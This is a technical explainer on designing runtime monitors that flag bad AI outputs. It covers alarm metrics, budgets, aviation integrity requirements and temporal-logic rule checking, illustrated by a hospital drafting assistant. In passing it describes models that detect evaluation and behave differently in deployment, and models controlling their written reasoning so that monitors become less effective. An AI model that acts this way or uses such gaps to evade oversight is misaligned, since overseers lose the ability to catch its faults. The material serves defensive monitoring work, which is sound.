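# Designing runtime monitors that flag untrustworthy AI outputs

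## What a runtime monitor does and how it is judged

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system in use and decides whether to raise an alarm. Here the system is an AI model, usually a large language model that answers users' questions. The monitor may read the question, the answer, the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer), or a record of the last few thousand answers. The operator chooses separately how to respond to an alarm, and can hold the answer back, stop the whole system, or escalate the answer by passing it to a stronger check or a person.

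The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) places monitoring between pre-release audits of a model and investigations of incidents after release. A monitor can have several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one for the company's internal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Its layers are, in order, probes (small classifiers that read activations), a reviewing model, investigating agents and human responders.

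### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test a model before release. These tests are useful, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, gives several reasons why they are not enough. Tests mostly run in controlled settings, while real users phrase things in ways testers did not anticipate. The same input can produce different outputs, so a model that answers a question correctly in testing may later get it wrong. The servers, tools and filters around the model also change. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed.

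Rare faults are also hard to find by testing. Suppose a dangerous error occurs in one answer out of 20,000. If the test cases resemble real traffic, a tester needs about 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, because (1 − 1/20,000)^60,000 is about 0.05. A service that writes 20,000 answers a day will produce the error about once a day.

*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordinary software also has latent bugs that appear only in service, even after extensive analysis. A monitor has the advantage of checking the real question and the real answer, sometimes early enough to block the answer. It doesn't improve the model, and it makes mistakes of its own.

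### One bad response, or a changed system

A hypothetical hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. The model writes 20,000 drafts a day, and 1% of them, or 200, are seriously wrong. One doubles the dose of a heart drug, and another tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. The other 19,800 are sound, though some are clumsy. In a real hospital, nobody would know which drafts were seriously wrong or exactly how many there were.

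The hospital might want a monitor to detect bad responses or changes in the system. A response-level alarm flags a single draft as bad. Typically the monitor gives the draft a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and compares it with a threshold. To detect a change in the system, the monitor compares the run of recent drafts with a baseline, which is a record of how the system used to behave, and raises a stream-level alarm if they differ enough.

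These questions can have different answers. Suppose an update from the model's supplier raises the share of seriously wrong drafts from 1% to 2%, or from 200 to 400 a day. A bad draft after the update may look just like a bad draft before it, so the change shows only in the count. Suppose instead that the supplier changes nothing and the assistant produces 200 bad drafts every day for a year. A perfect stream-level monitor would raise no alarm, because the rate hasn't changed. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter on industrial quality, explains that a process can be "in control", meaning predictable, while its average level is unacceptable.

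After a response-level alarm, someone can withhold or rewrite the draft, but a stream-level alarm may not point to a particular draft, so someone has to find the cause and perhaps go back to the previous version of the model. The cause may also be harmless. For example, a flu outbreak changes what patients write about, and a monitor that tracks the mix of topics will react even if every reply is fine.

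A hospital that can afford both kinds of monitor should probably run both, and the stream-level monitor can look for a change in the response-level scores. But the hospital should not buy a stream-level monitor expecting it to catch the 200.

Before counting any alarms, the operator also has to choose the alarm unit, the piece of work for which one alarm is counted and handled. In the hospital, it is a single response. For an agent that takes a hundred steps to finish a job, the whole task may be the better unit, because one step can look harmless on its own.

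### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Every response that passes a response-level monitor ends up in one of four cells.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Response is bad** | Detection (D) | Miss (M) |
| **Response is sound** | False alarm (F) | Correct pass (C) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Detection rate = D / (D + M), the share of bad responses that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the remainder, M / (D + M).
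- False alarm rate = F / (F + C), the share of sound responses that it flags.
- Precision = D / (D + F), the share of flagged responses that are in fact bad.

In the hospital, D + M is 200 a day and F + C is 19,800 a day, whichever monitor is installed. The monitor affects only how the 200 split between D and M and how the 19,800 split between F and C.

The false alarm rate is the share of sound responses that the monitor flags. It can be mistaken for the share of alarms that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. The two can differ greatly when bad responses are rare. Precision depends on how common bad responses are, so a monitor can have the same detection rate and false alarm rate in a second hospital but quite different precision.

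Accuracy, the share of all responses that the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless as a measure of performance. A monitor that never raised an alarm would classify about 19,800 of the 20,000 drafts correctly, which is 99% accuracy, but it would catch nothing. The detection rate alone is no better, because a monitor can get a perfect score by flagging everything.

The table fits stream-level alarms badly, since there is no single response to call bad or sound. These alarms are judged by their detection delay, which is the time or number of observations between a fault and its alarm. This delay has to be weighed against how long the monitor runs between false alarms. Statisticians measure both with the average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm, which should be long while nothing has changed and short once something has. If the hospital's error share doubles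 as above, each day of delay lets through 200 bad drafts beyond the usual 200. Delay also matters for single responses, because an alarm can only prompt a correction once the reply has gone out.

All these measures assume that somebody eventually finds out which responses were bad, but once a monitor is in use, that often doesn't happen. Dolin and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, describe true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Misses are especially hard to find, because staff look at flagged drafts but have no reason to reopen unflagged ones. An operator who studies only the alarms can therefore estimate precision quite well but learn almost nothing about the detection rate.

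### The state of practice

Missing labels are one of many complaints that Rao and colleagues gathered. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff with 33 attendees, one for invited outside experts with 26, and a large one with 157. About 200 of the participants came from outside the federal government. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The team also reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87.

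This is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but not of how well any particular monitor works, since nobody measured one. The hosts worked from notes because they did not record the sessions. The literature covered ends in June 2025, so newer methods are absent.

The publication sorts monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system continues to work as intended.
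- **Operational:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it withstands attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it keeps to laws, standards and directives.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

Monitoring in this scheme means any measurement after release, including field studies and user surveys, so it covers far more than programs that raise alarms. The hospital's wrong drafts belong mainly under functionality. In that category, practitioners seemed less troubled about what to monitor than about how to do it. They wanted to know how to set a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and how to notice that a model has gone stale.

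Across all six categories, practitioners lacked methods they could trust. One attendee spoke of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Another asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them. Attendees were also unsure what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. Part of the difficulty is that each use needs its own measures. A threshold that suits a hospital's drafts means little to a bank, for example, which makes it hard to build a common tool.

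Kemell and colleagues, one of the teams in the literature review, suggest that useful methods may already exist in "relevant research that is simply framed differently". Rao and colleagues add that people in AI may be overlooking research on monitoring from other fields. This point deserves more attention than the publication gives it. It seems likely to be right, since engineers routinely dealt with baselines, deviation thresholds and slow drift long before language models existed.

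### Three older traditions

**Control charts** come from factories. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern one in a memorandum of May 16, 1924, and published a book on the method in 1931. As NIST's handbook explains, the method compares what is happening today with what happened before. Engineers record how a process normally performs, compute limits within which most measurements should fall, and investigate points outside them. Control charts are also used in medicine. *Bridging the Silos*, which compares two schools of health care research, counts them among the foundations of quality improvement in that field. A control chart addresses the stream-level question, but it needs a baseline that stays valid, which is hard to maintain when suppliers update models and users change what they ask.

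**Runtime verification** comes from computer science. Engineers would like to prove a program correct before running it, but a large program can often reach too many states to explore. In runtime verification, an engineer instead writes a formal rule, and a tool turns the rule into a monitor that checks the events of a single execution as it happens. In the hospital, for example, a rule might require the assistant to look up a patient's allergies before it names a drug. The monitor reads events in order and reports a violation as soon as a drug name appears with no lookup before it. According to Sánchez and colleagues, this approach is more widely applicable but less complete, because the monitor never sees the executions that did not happen. However, it gives engineers very precise information about the execution they did observe, according to *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), an activity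 report from a European research network. The approach is hard to apply to language models because it needs a formal rule, and nobody has a formal definition of seriously wrong medical advice.

**Fault detection** developed in fields such as aircraft, chemical plants and satellite navigation, where a sensor can fail while its readings still look plausible. Engineers compare each measurement with the value expected from redundant information, and call the difference a residual. If two airspeed sensors agree and a third reads 40 knots lower, the third is suspect, even though nobody knows the true airspeed. Similarly, a satellite receiver needs four satellites to compute its position and correct its clock, and a fifth lets it check whether the measurements are consistent. This approach is attractive for monitoring AI because a residual can expose a fault without a labelled answer. But it relies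 on redundant sources that do not all fail together, and two language models trained on much the same text may well share their mistakes.

### What makes a system monitorable

The older fields and AI safety researchers use "monitorable" with different meanings. In runtime verification, it describes a rule, or property. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) calls a property monitorable if a monitor can verify it at runtime. "Every message eventually gets a reply" is not monitorable, because a missing reply may still arrive and a later message may still go unanswered. However long the monitor watches, it can never reach a final verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that such rules can still yield partial monitors, which check part of what the rule requires.

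In AI safety, monitorability describes the AI system, and it comes in degrees. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on December 2, defines it as how well people can establish, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it works as intended. This definition includes ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, so it covers the hospital assistant. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI released the same day, defines monitorability more narrowly, as how well overseers can catch an agent whose behaviour is unwanted. This is close to the detection rate in the table above.

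On either definition, how much a monitor catches depends partly on the model it watches. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing frontier models before release, and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything out, and how far they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor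 through their written reasoning.

How much this matters depends on what a monitor reads. If the model's reasoning becomes uninformative, a monitor that searches it for signs of trouble could become much less effective, while one that compares the hospital's drafts with the patient's record is little affected because it doesn't need the chain of thought. In both cases, a hospital that switches to a new model has to measure the detection rate again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

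## Specifying what an alarm must catch, how fast and at what cost

Before building a monitor, designers have to decide what the alarm must catch, how soon it must come, and how many false alarms and missed errors are acceptable. Aviation standards set these requirements in advance, as numbers. A pilot descending through cloud may rely on satellites for the aircraft's height and can't see when that height is wrong, so a vague promise of a warning would be of little use.

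### The requirements for a satellite-guided approach

The basic figures come from *Annex 10*, a standard set by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* applies them to an approach in which satellites guide the aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground. In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the aircraft's receiver checks its satellite measurements against one another.

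The alert limit is the largest position error that may go unreported, which for this approach is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. The time to alert is 6 seconds, so the pilot must be warned within 6 seconds of the error exceeding the limit. The integrity requirement limits the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning to 2 in 10 million per approach. Engineers call such an event hazardously misleading information, because the pilot is following a wrong position that looks right. The chapter's design separately limits false alerts to 4 in a million per 15 seconds.

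The limits in *Annex 10* vary with the phase of flight, because an error that is harmless over an ocean could be fatal near a runway.

| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over an ocean | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km | none | 15 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds |
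| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds |

The integrity requirement applies to the satellites and the monitor together. Roughly, it limits the probability of a fault multiplied by the probability that the monitor misses it. If a dangerous fault arose in 1 approach in 100,000, the monitor could miss 1 fault in 50 and still meet the limit of 2 in 10 million. The hospital assistant, however, is seriously wrong in 1 draft in 100. To meet the same limit, its monitor could miss only 1 bad draft in 50,000, or about one miss every 250 days. The hospital should therefore copy the form of aviation's requirement but choose its own numbers.

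### Integrity against continuity

Continuity is the probability that a system keeps working throughout an operation, given that it was working at the start. Under *Annex 10*, any alert during an approach counts as a loss of continuity, whether a real failure or chance caused it. The standard allows 8 losses per million 15-second periods from all causes. The designers allotted half of this to false alerts from the receiver, which gives the figure of 4 in a million.

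Integrity and continuity need separate requirements because a monitor can trivially satisfy integrity by always raising an alarm, or continuity by never raising one. Lowering the alarm threshold lets the monitor detect smaller faults but also makes ordinary noise more likely to trigger an alarm. If both requirements are fixed in advance, a designer can't quietly sacrifice one to improve the other.

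The design allows at least 20 times as many false alerts per approach as hazardous misses, because after an alert the pilot can climb away and try again, or use another navigation aid. An early ICAO manual treats false alerts as a question of efficiency rather than safety, since pilots also climb away whenever they reach the minimum altitude and can't see the runway. But *Annex 10* mentions a safety assessment of one system which concluded that, in the circumstances it examined, continuing the service was safer than withholding it.

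Engineers also make different assumptions for the two requirements. *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), a US Federal Aviation Administration report on satellite navigation, allows for extreme conditions when calculating integrity but uses realistic ones when calculating continuity. The hospital could similarly use a pessimistic detection rate to estimate harm to patients and a realistic alarm rate to plan staffing.

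Sometimes no threshold meets both requirements, and the service is then unavailable for that operation. Likewise, if no threshold works for questions about insulin doses, hospital staff should write those replies themselves.

### Writing the hospital's specification

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proposes an eight-field contract for anyone who claims that a monitor works. Gao wrote it for probes, but the fields suit other monitors. The hospital might fill them in as follows.

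| Field | What it fixes | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score should predict | A patient who followed the draft could suffer serious harm |
| Observability | The information available at that moment, including to rival methods | The patient's message, the medical record and the full draft |
| Identity | Which cases must stay together when the hospital splits its data | All messages from one patient |
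| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | After the draft is complete and before it goes out |
| Unit | What one alarm is counted on | One draft |
| Comparator | The simpler method that the monitor should beat | A search for drug names and emergency symptoms |
| Calibration | The cases and the rule that fix the threshold | Recent graded drafts from the same clinics |
| Cost | Delay, computing, review work and harm from intervening | Nursing time and later replies |

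Changing one entry can change what a test result means. For example, if the hospital knows only the false alarm rate for single drafts, it can't tell how many whole conversations will trigger an alarm.

The target needs particular care. The hospital defines its target by what could happen to a patient who followed the advice. "Wrong" would be too broad, because it would include a misspelt name. "Different from what a doctor would write" would also be too broad, because clinicians' replies to the same message can vary with, for instance, their relationship with the patient, according to *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026).

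The monitor can read the score at three points. During generation, it can stop a bad draft early, but it has only part of the text. Before the reply is sent, it has the whole draft and can hold it back, which delays the reply. After the reply is sent, it may have more evidence, such as a confused answer from the patient, but staff can only send a correction. How quickly the monitor must alert staff then depends on the harm. For example, a correction to a doubled dose has to arrive before the patient takes the next tablet.

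Gao designed the contract to judge evidence about a monitor, so it has no separate fields for what happens after an alarm or how soon it must happen. The hospital should add both. In this illustration, a flagged draft goes to a nurse, who approves or rewrites it within 30 minutes. If the patient's message describes a possible emergency, the patient immediately receives a standard instruction to call an ambulance, because a false alarm could otherwise delay urgent advice.

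Suppose the hospital also sets its two budgets, accepting at most 20 misses a day among 200 bad drafts (10%) and at most 198 false alarms a day among 19,800 sound drafts (1%). A monitor that exactly met both budgets would raise 378 alarms a day, 180 on bad drafts and 198 on sound ones. Nurses would spend about 19 hours a day reviewing them at three minutes each.

Gao writes the choice of threshold as

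maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α,

where t is the threshold, R₁ is the detection rate, R₀ is the false alarm rate and α is the false alarm budget. An operator who can put a value on each outcome may instead maximise bR₁(t) − cR₀(t) − C(t), where b is the benefit of detection, c is the cost of false alarms and C is the cost of running the monitor.

As an example of the cost version, suppose a lower threshold would reduce the hospital's misses from 20 to 10 a day but increase its false alarms from 198 to 990. Staff would have to review 792 more false alarms to catch 10 more bad drafts, or about 79 for each. At three minutes per review, this is roughly four hours of nursing time per additional bad draft caught. That seems worthwhile to prevent a dangerous overdose, but it may not be if most "seriously wrong" drafts would have led to nothing worse than a wasted appointment. Gao did not measure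 the costs of human review or blocked actions, so the hospital would have to estimate them.

An overall budget can also hide differences between groups. If 5% of the sound drafts answer messages in Spanish, that is 990 drafts a day. All 198 false alarms could fall on those drafts, giving Spanish speakers a false alarm rate of 20% while the overall rate stayed at 1%. Gao notes that an operator can apply the limit to the worst-affected group instead, but this requires enough labelled cases from every group.

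### When one piece of work gets several checks

The false alarm budget applies to the whole alarm unit, but many monitors score smaller pieces of it. A monitor might score each sentence of a draft, or each step of an agent's task, and raise an alarm if any score crosses the threshold. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of sentences or steps.

Let p be the false alarm rate of one check and n the number of checks on a sound unit. If the checks are independent, the probability that none of them gives a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The false alarm rate for the whole unit is therefore

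R₀ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, the rate rises to 22.6% for 5 checks, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. If the hospital's drafts had 10 sentences each, a sentence monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 7,900 sound drafts a day.

Checks on the same draft are seldom independent, because an unusual writing style may raise the score of every sentence. Without any assumption about dependence, Gao gives the bounds

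p ≤ R₀ ≤ min(1, np).

The false-alarm rate for whole drafts is lowest when all the checks give false alarms on the same drafts, and highest when no two checks give a false alarm on the same draft. For 10 checks at 5% each, it lies between 5% and 50%, or between 990 and 9,900 sound drafts a day. More data on single sentences would not narrow this range, so the hospital has to measure false alarms on whole drafts.

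The upper bound also gives a safe way to convert a false alarm budget per unit into one per check. If the budget per unit is α, setting p = α/n keeps the unit's false alarm rate at or below α, however the checks depend on one another. With a budget of 1% per draft and 10 sentences, each sentence gets 0.1%. If the checks are independent, the exact value is p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), or 0.1005%, so the hospital loses almost nothing by using the bound. It loses more if the checks are strongly dependent. If all 10 sentences tended to give false alarms together, 0.1% per sentence would produce only about 0.1% per draft, and the threshold would be stricter than necessary and miss more bad drafts.

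Satellite navigation has the same problem, because the receiver runs a separate test for each kind of fault and repeats its tests throughout the approach. The design in *Advanced RAIM* splits the false alert budget equally among the tests. To account for the repetition, Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, count at most 25 effective checks per approach, because the approach lasts 150 seconds and the time to alert is 6 seconds. An integrity budget of 2 in 10 million per approach then leaves 8 in a billion per check. They also divide the false alert budget among checks.

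If errors change slowly, consecutive measurements largely repeat each other, so they may count as fewer checks. For this reason, the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup, a joint US and European group, applied a continuity budget written for 15 seconds to a whole 150-second approach in a 2019 reference design. *Evaluating integrity and continuity over time in advanced RAIM* gives a way to estimate the effective number of checks. The hospital has a simpler option, which follows from how Gao defines the unit's score. It can take the highest sentence score in each sound draft and set the threshold so that only 1% of these maximum scores exceed it. This accounts for the dependence between sentences without modeling it, as long as future drafts resemble the graded ones.

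The right unit depends on how staff handle an alarm. If a nurse reads the whole conversation whenever one draft is flagged, the conversation is the sensible unit, because five alarms in it take about as much work as one. But a conversation can contain both sound and bad drafts, and an alarm on a sound draft does not necessarily detect the bad one. Gao counts such alarms separately from detections, and the hospital should too, unless its nurses reliably find the bad draft once they open the conversation.

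### Where the comparison breaks down

A receiver can calculate a bound on its position error and compare it with the 35-metre alert limit, but a monitor's score for a draft doesn't measure how much harm the draft could do. Even in aviation, one limit was not enough. The FAA added a requirement for vertical errors above 15 metres because errors well within the alert limit can still increase the crew's workload and lead to a dangerously steep landing. Aviation also grades failures by consequence, from "no effect" to "catastrophic". The hospital could use similar grades to set a smaller miss budget for a fatal dose than for a wasted appointment, but someone would have to assign them.

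The probability of a fault is also much harder to know. GPS has had about three major faults a year, according to the FAA report, or roughly 1 in 100,000 per satellite per hour. *Advanced RAIM* also calls for satellite operators to publish commitments on how often faults will occur and how quickly they will remove them, because such a record is not sufficient by itself. A hospital is unlikely to have a comparable commitment for its own patients' messages, and a model update could make the past record irrelevant.

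The hospital can estimate the error rate by having clinicians grade a random sample. Suppose they find 10 seriously wrong drafts in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 100 to 370 bad drafts a day. A limit of 20 misses a day could then require a detection rate of about 80% to 95%.

Clinicians often disagree about which drafts are seriously wrong, though all of this assumes that they agree. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a six-point scale to rate the accuracy and safety of advice from AI tools that tell patients how urgently they need care. They gave the same score in only 37.5% of cases, but were within one point of each other in 87.5%. A coarser scale would remove many of these small differences. It would not help with the disagreements in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where clinicians rated how chatbots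 dealt with suicide risk. Of the 229 disagreements, the most common kind (27.5%) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

A written rule can settle disagreements that come from an unclear definition. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) had two raters independently judge 128 answers to medical questions in English and Hausa. The raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 82.8% of cases. But most answers were not harmful, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22.

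Nearly all of the 22 disagreements concerned garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater looked for harmful content, while the other considered what would happen to the patient and counted a reply as harmful if it failed to pass on urgent advice. The researchers adopted the second approach as a rule for emergencies. The share of harmful Hausa answers from the smaller, locally run models was 25% under this rule, compared with 38% under the original labels.

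The hospital would face the same choice with a draft that tells a patient with chest pain nothing false but never mentions an ambulance. It needs to choose before setting a miss budget, because the rule affects how many drafts count as bad. It should also have two clinicians independently apply the rule to new drafts. Oladimeji and colleagues settled their 22 cases without repeating the independent grading, and they caution that the settled labels are not evidence that raters would now agree.

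## Checking outputs against written rules

The hospital can write some of its requirements as exact rules. One might be that the assistant must not state a dose unless it has read the patient's record earlier in the conversation. Checking this rule requires only the order of events, not a judgment of the advice. Runtime verification turns such a rule into a program that checks each conversation as it happens.

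### From a rule to a verdict

The program works on a trace, an ordered list of events. Each event records whether a few basic statements are true, such as "the assistant read the record" or "the draft states a dose". *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the instrumentation, which produces these observations, from the monitor, which compares them with the rule. In ordinary software the instrumentation can be a simple log, but for a language model part of it has to interpret text.

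An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. The hospital's rule becomes

G(dose → O read),

where G means "at every event", the arrow means "if, then", and O means "at this event or an earlier one". A tool then compiles the formula into a small state machine, which here has three states. It starts in Waiting. If the assistant reads the record, it moves to Cleared, and no later event can break the rule. If a dose comes first, it moves to Broken, and no later event can repair the damage. Any other event leaves the state unchanged.

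| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient asks how much of a heart drug to take | Waiting | Not yet known |
| 2. The assistant looks up the drug in a reference guide | Waiting | Not yet known |
| 3. The assistant writes a sentence that states a dose | Broken | Violated |
| 4. The assistant reads the patient's record | Broken | Violated |
| 5. The assistant finishes the draft | Broken | Violated |

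If events 3 and 4 changed places, the verdict would become "satisfied" as soon as the assistant read the record. The monitor stores only its current state, so processing each event takes no more computing resources in a long conversation than in a short one.

This rule has a gap. A woman might ask about her own tablets and then about her mother's, and reading the daughter's record would clear both doses. The hospital really needs the rule to hold for every patient p:

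G ∀p (dose(p) → O read(p)).

The monitor now has to track whose records the assistant has read. It also can't return "satisfied" while the conversation is open, because another patient may come up. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies rules of this form to AI agents. One rule flags any bank transfer to a payee who hasn't appeared earlier in the account data.

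Several other groups have adapted temporal logic to language models. TemporalGuard (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to constrain conversations, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a related system. *LogicGuard* (2025) describes state machines that check each step an agent takes while doing household tasks or mining diamonds in Minecraft.

### Rules that never reach a verdict

A monitor can report "violated" only if every possible continuation of the trace breaks the rule, and "satisfied" only if every continuation keeps it. It can never report either for the earlier example, "every message eventually gets a reply".

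Adding a deadline solves this. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a state machine for rules of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within K steps". When A happens, the machine starts counting down from K. It returns to idle if B happens in time and reports a violation if the countdown runs out. One of the paper's traffic rules gives a car 100 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or 10 seconds in total, to start moving after a light turns green. The hospital could similarly require an answer to a possible emergency within five minutes.

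Another solution is to judge only the trace so far. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect users who coax a chatbot into harmful help over several messages. It uses 15 basic facts and 10 forbidden patterns. A formula such as F(p ∧ X q) matches if fact p holds in some exchange and fact q holds in the next one. A match is final, so it can trigger an alarm at once. Under this approach, "every message eventually gets a reply" counts as false until the reply arrives, so the hospital would check it only when a conversation closes.

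Plain temporal logic can't express rolling rates, because it treats each fact as true or false and has no operator for an average or a percentage. Versions with time limits can express small counts. For example, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a third use of a device within six hours. But checking whether more than 2% of today's drafts broke the dose rule requires arithmetic over thousands of events, which calls for tools that process streams of numbers, or for control charts.

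### Margins instead of yes or no

A rule about a number can return a margin instead of a verdict. Signal temporal logic, which engineers use for quantities such as speed and distance, defines this margin, called robustness, step by step:

- For "x is at most c", the margin is c − x.
- For "not A", it is the margin of A with its sign reversed.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "A or B" the larger.
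- For "always A", it is the smallest margin of A over the period, and for "eventually A" the largest.

A trace satisfies the rule if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Suppose a patient's maximum daily dose is 100 mg. A draft that states 80 mg has a margin of 20 mg, and one that states 98 mg has a margin of 2 mg. Both obey the rule, but the hospital could require a margin of at least 10 mg and flag the second. This required margin is the alarm threshold, and raising it brings earlier warnings but more false alarms.

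Margins in different units are hard to combine. Suppose the rule also requires a reply within 30 minutes, and 27 have passed. The combined margin is the smaller of 20 and 3, which is the time margin. If the hospital measured time in seconds, the margins would be 20 and 180, and the dose margin would be the smaller one. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.2 and 0.1, which don't depend on the units, but a tenth of the time limit may not matter as much as a tenth of the dose limit.

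Wang, Poskitt and colleagues attribute the poor performance of REDriver, an earlier margin-based monitor for self-driving cars, to this problem. At its lowest setting, REDriver gave no advance warning in three of seven scenarios. It warned in all seven at its highest setting, but the comparison doesn't include false alarms, so it is unclear how many came with the better warnings.

Most statements about language have no margin to compute. A monitor can calculate that a dose is 2 mg below a limit, but it can't measure how close a reply is to giving a diagnosis in the same way. A classifier's score can stand in for that distance, but any error in the score then carries over into the result.

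### Predicting a violation

A predictive monitor estimates what is likely to happen next, while the monitors described so far react to what has already happened. ProbGuard (first called Pro2Guard) reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The system counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe combination, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

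Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on driving software in a simulator, where the results depended heavily on the threshold. On safe runs, the false alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The longest average warning time in any scenario was 38.66 seconds, at the strictest threshold of 0.7, but an alarm at that threshold isn't useful for prediction because every safe run also triggers one. At 0.3, the average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and three of the seven were shorter than one second.

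The probabilities are also rough. The researchers learned each model from 30 recorded runs, but by their own analysis they needed at least 185 to support even the weaker of two formal guarantees. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current facts, not how the system reached them. That seems doubtful for a conversation, where a patient's first message can change the meaning of the tenth. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, suggests having a language model propose likely continuations and a formal monitor judge them, but reports no experiment testing this.

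### Flagging, blocking and falling back

After a violation, the operator can flag the output, block it, or replace it with something simpler and more trusted. Only flagging still works after the reply has gone out. Li and colleagues use the same state machines for both blocking and flagging. Their system blocks by holding each reply in a private buffer until the check is complete, and flags by auditing finished conversations.

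*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, which can be to ask the user, make the model examine its own plan, carry out a prescribed action, or stop. Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, whose runs typically last 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for household agents, whose runs typically last 9.82 seconds. The delay is therefore negligible unless the rule calls for a person or another model.

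In the household test, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it had completed without AgentSpec. This is a good result, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test set, so the rules might well fail to catch hazards that nobody had described.

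ProbGuard's household tests, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, show how much depends on the response.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The agent completed over four-fifths fewer tasks under the stricter stopping rule. A warning at the same threshold preserved most of the completed tasks but allowed over five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping did. Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds, but the researchers cut the delay to less than 50 milliseconds by computing the probabilities in advance.

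Another response is to make the model try again. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath and colleagues (2025) check an agent's actions while the model is still generating them. If an action would break a rule, their system goes back and generates one that complies. They report 100% conformance and no harm in tests that included retail customer service and airline booking. However, conformance is easier to guarantee for rules about tool calls than for rules about prose. If the hospital's assistant is told not to state an unsupported dose, it might still write "take twice your usual amount", which a detector that looks for numbers would miss.

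A fallback avoids this by taking the model out of the decision. If a draft breaks the dose rule, the hospital could instead send a fixed message that clinicians have already approved, telling the patient that a nurse will reply and when to call an ambulance. The message is less helpful than a good draft, but staff only have to check its wording once. They still have to check that it is safe in each situation where the monitor might use it. In AgentSpec's driving tests, a rule written by a language model made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which could cause an accident.

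### Why an exact rule still gives false alarms

The logic is dependable. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same rules over 483 recorded attacks with four monitoring programs, and all four flagged the same 347. False alarms can instead arise when the rule is wrong, the trace lacks an event, or the instrumentation records a basic fact incorrectly.

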